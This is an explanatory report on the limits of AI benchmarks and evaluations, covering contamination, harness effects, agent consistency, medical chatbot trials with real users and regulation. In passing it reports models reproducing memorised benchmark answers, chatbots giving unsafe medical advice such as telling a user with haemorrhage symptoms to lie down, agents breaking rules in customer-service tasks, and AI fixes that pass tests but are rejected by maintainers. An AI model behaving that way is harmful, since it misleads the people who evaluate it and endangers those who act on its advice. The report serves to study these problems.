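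Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict from a person's age, sex, race and education whether they earn over $50,000. Models score worse if their predictions differ between groups. Models that did better on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this one. Desai and colleagues suggest that models that have learned more about real inequality make predictions that differ more between groups.

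Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-text answers ranked models similarly, whatever their topic. Sharing this kind of grader predicted agreement between two benchmarks much better than sharing a topic did. When safety tests agree only weakly, one can't substitute for the others. The tests may still be well made, because "bias" may cover several separate qualities.

Tests of robustness have the same limit, because a claim that an agent is "robust" applies only to the changes it was tested on. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change for an agent that learns by trial and error: its starting point, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. No method did best under every kind of change, and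 none of the selected studies had tested changes in what the agent observes or how its actions are carried out.

### Had the answers leaked into training?

The rebuilt ImageNet test gave little evidence that years of reuse had made the original images a less valid test. Benchmarks are more likely to be compromised for language models, which learn from text and code on the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are public.

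SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which created the set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's researchers used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identifier.

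OpenAI also found flaws in the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, such as a hidden test that requires a function name the bug report never mentions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further genuine progress.

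OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject correct work, and others have tests so loose that they accept incomplete work. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The pass rate therefore doesn't show what share of the tasks a model solved.

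Keeping the tasks secret reduces the risk. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest for solving abstract puzzles, gives leading scores only for private or semi-private task sets.

### How much does the setup change the score?

A language model needs surrounding software, called a *harness*, which controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

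| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap was widest at low effort, at about 80 points, and was still 36 points at maximum effort.

The harness explains only part of the high score that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes to it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two changes raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The harness made a large difference to both models, but the earlier one still scored far below 99.9%.

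ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the adapted one to show what a model can do with its developer's own features. A company building on the model needs the score for the setup it will run. If its software discards the model's reasoning after each request, the lower score is the better guide.

The test setup can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large study that gave models worked examples before each question. On ten benchmarks, the two studies produced similar rankings of the models they had in common (average correlation 0.74). On four that score free-text answers by exact match, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because models that weren't shown examples formatted their answers differently.

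### What can a clean test record rule out?

Suppose a model passes all n trials of a test. If the trials are independent and its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n.

| Trials with no failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures per million uses at that rate |
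|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit is looser for small groups. If only 50 of 1,000 test patients belong to a minority, a perfect record rules out a failure rate above 0.3% overall but only above about 6% for that minority. The earlier OODSelect results show that this matters in practice, since accuracy can rise on average while it falls for a large group of cases.

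The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't repeat each other. Fifty rewordings of one question provide less evidence than fifty different questions. Testing alone is not feasible for the rarest and worst failures. The American aviation regulator's target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and confirming it this way would take three billion hours without such an error.

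Failures also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step the figure is 95%, and to reach 99% over the whole task each step must succeed 99.98% of the time. This calculation assumes that every error is fatal and every step is independent. Real agents can notice and repair some errors, so it is too pessimistic for tasks where mistakes are visible and reversible. It is more realistic for actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file.

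### Does the same model give the same result twice?

A single run of a benchmark can't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They measured *outcome consistency* as the average over tasks of

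(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The result is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way and 0 if half succeed.

Suppose agent A always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, while agent B solves each task in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is 0.36. The chance that B solves a given task five times in a row is 33%. A user of A can learn which two tasks to do by hand, but a user of B has to check everything.

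Consistency was low for all 15 models, even with randomness set to its minimum wherever a model allowed it. Small differences in how servers process requests can change an answer. Answers varied between runs of the same trained model, not only between separately trained copies as in the underspecification experiments.

Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still changed many models' results. The models were more robust to simulated technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding.

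Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The formula may explain part of this, because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1 for that task. The study also covers only two benchmarks, each with one harness.

Some kinds of reliability improved with capability. The most capable recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better than that of earlier models. But on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and the most recent ones were sometimes worse. An agent needs this ability if a company wants it to pass doubtful cases to a person.

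### Do scores predict what happens when people use the model?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses the term *criterion validity* to mean that differences in scores correspond to differences in an outcome that matters outside the test. Few researchers have measured it. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only about half came with any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

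One of the clearest tests comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults a description of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Doctors had written ten such cases and agreed on the right course of action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

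When given the full case directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than these users. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for their users, who did about as well as the control group.

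The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The chatbots also suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of which were right, and people weren't good at picking the right one.

Some of the chatbots' advice didn't fit the person's situation. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Another focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the case. In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

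Standard tests didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the same models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the exam questions while human accuracy was below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, weren't a good substitute for the participants either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each case didn't predict which cases real people would get right.

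The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a case, not feeling ill themselves. Both could change the size of the gap, but a test of the model alone still doesn't measure how well people do when they use it.

METR, an AI evaluation organisation, made a similar comparison for software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

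After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than on the tests. Reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the bug. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work, so the agents might have written acceptable fixes if they had been able to revise theirs. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

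METR also had maintainers review fixes that had failed the automated tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem in 27. Failing the tests was therefore good evidence that a fix was bad, though passing them was much weaker evidence that it was good. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose with newer models, but perhaps more slowly than the test scores. That trend is uncertain, because it was no longer significant when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

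*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often brought little reliable benefit. Because the cases are a selection, they show that this can happen in each field but not how common it is.

### What would be stronger evidence?

Stress tests can find known weaknesses with little effort, but they can't find problems that nobody thought to test for. For an agent, Rabanser and colleagues recommend running each task several times, rewording the instructions and altering the tools, and repeating these tests as the surrounding systems change.

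*Local validation* tests the model on cases from the site where it will be used. This is often difficult because the correct answers are missing or exist only for people someone chose to examine. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's error at a new site from that site's unlabelled cases.

Suppose the developer's hospital has 200 patients with a fever and 800 without. Doctors order the confirming test for 180 of the first group but only 80 of the second. The model is wrong for 10% of the tested patients with a fever and 30% of the tested patients without one, which is 42 errors in 260, or 16%. At the new hospital, only 10% of patients have a fever. The expected error there is

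0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%

Correcting only for the different mix of patients would give 20%, and correcting only for the selective testing would give 26%. Ulichney and Coston correct for both across many features at once, and add a correction for errors in the estimates. On American intensive-care records, their method came closer to the true error than methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

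The method assumes that tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same outcomes, and that features and outcomes are related in the same way at both hospitals. The available data can't confirm either assumption, and a new scanner or a different way of recording diagnoses would violate the second. The estimate can therefore help reject a bad model early, but it can't replace checking real cases.

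A *silent trial* provides those cases without risk to patients, but it can't measure how staff respond to the model. Measuring that requires a trial with real users, like the chatbot study or the randomised trial of breast screening. Bean and colleagues recommend such trials before any public release of a medical chatbot.

A *staged release* gives the system to a few users first. If 3,000 uses pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but a wider release of 300,000 uses could still bring up to 300 serious failures. *Monitoring* therefore has to continue after the full release, and someone has to check a sample of the cases where the system raised no alarm.

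How reliable a system needs to be depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right and whose failures follow no pattern. It can still help someone who reviews its work, but it isn't good enough to run unsupervised.

### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and the AI in many medical devices. Providers must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, though the Act sets no minimum score, and they must state the accuracy in the instructions. Their data must reflect the people and place the system is intended for. They must also test the system against criteria they set in advance, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

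As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to recruitment software from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the dates in force may have changed.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. Most AI devices reach the market when the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a randomised trial. Under a 2022 law, makers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, and updates that follow the approved plan don't need a new application. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have followed ISO 13485, an international standard that covers design validation and feedback from use. Makers must report deaths and serious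 injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers report accuracy for separate groups of patients and plan how to monitor it, but FDA guidance isn't binding.

The EU AI Act requires a hospital that buys a high-risk system to monitor it and, where the hospital controls the input data, to make sure the data suit the system's purpose. US medical device rules mainly bind the maker, and they don't require a hospital to validate the model on its own patients before using it.
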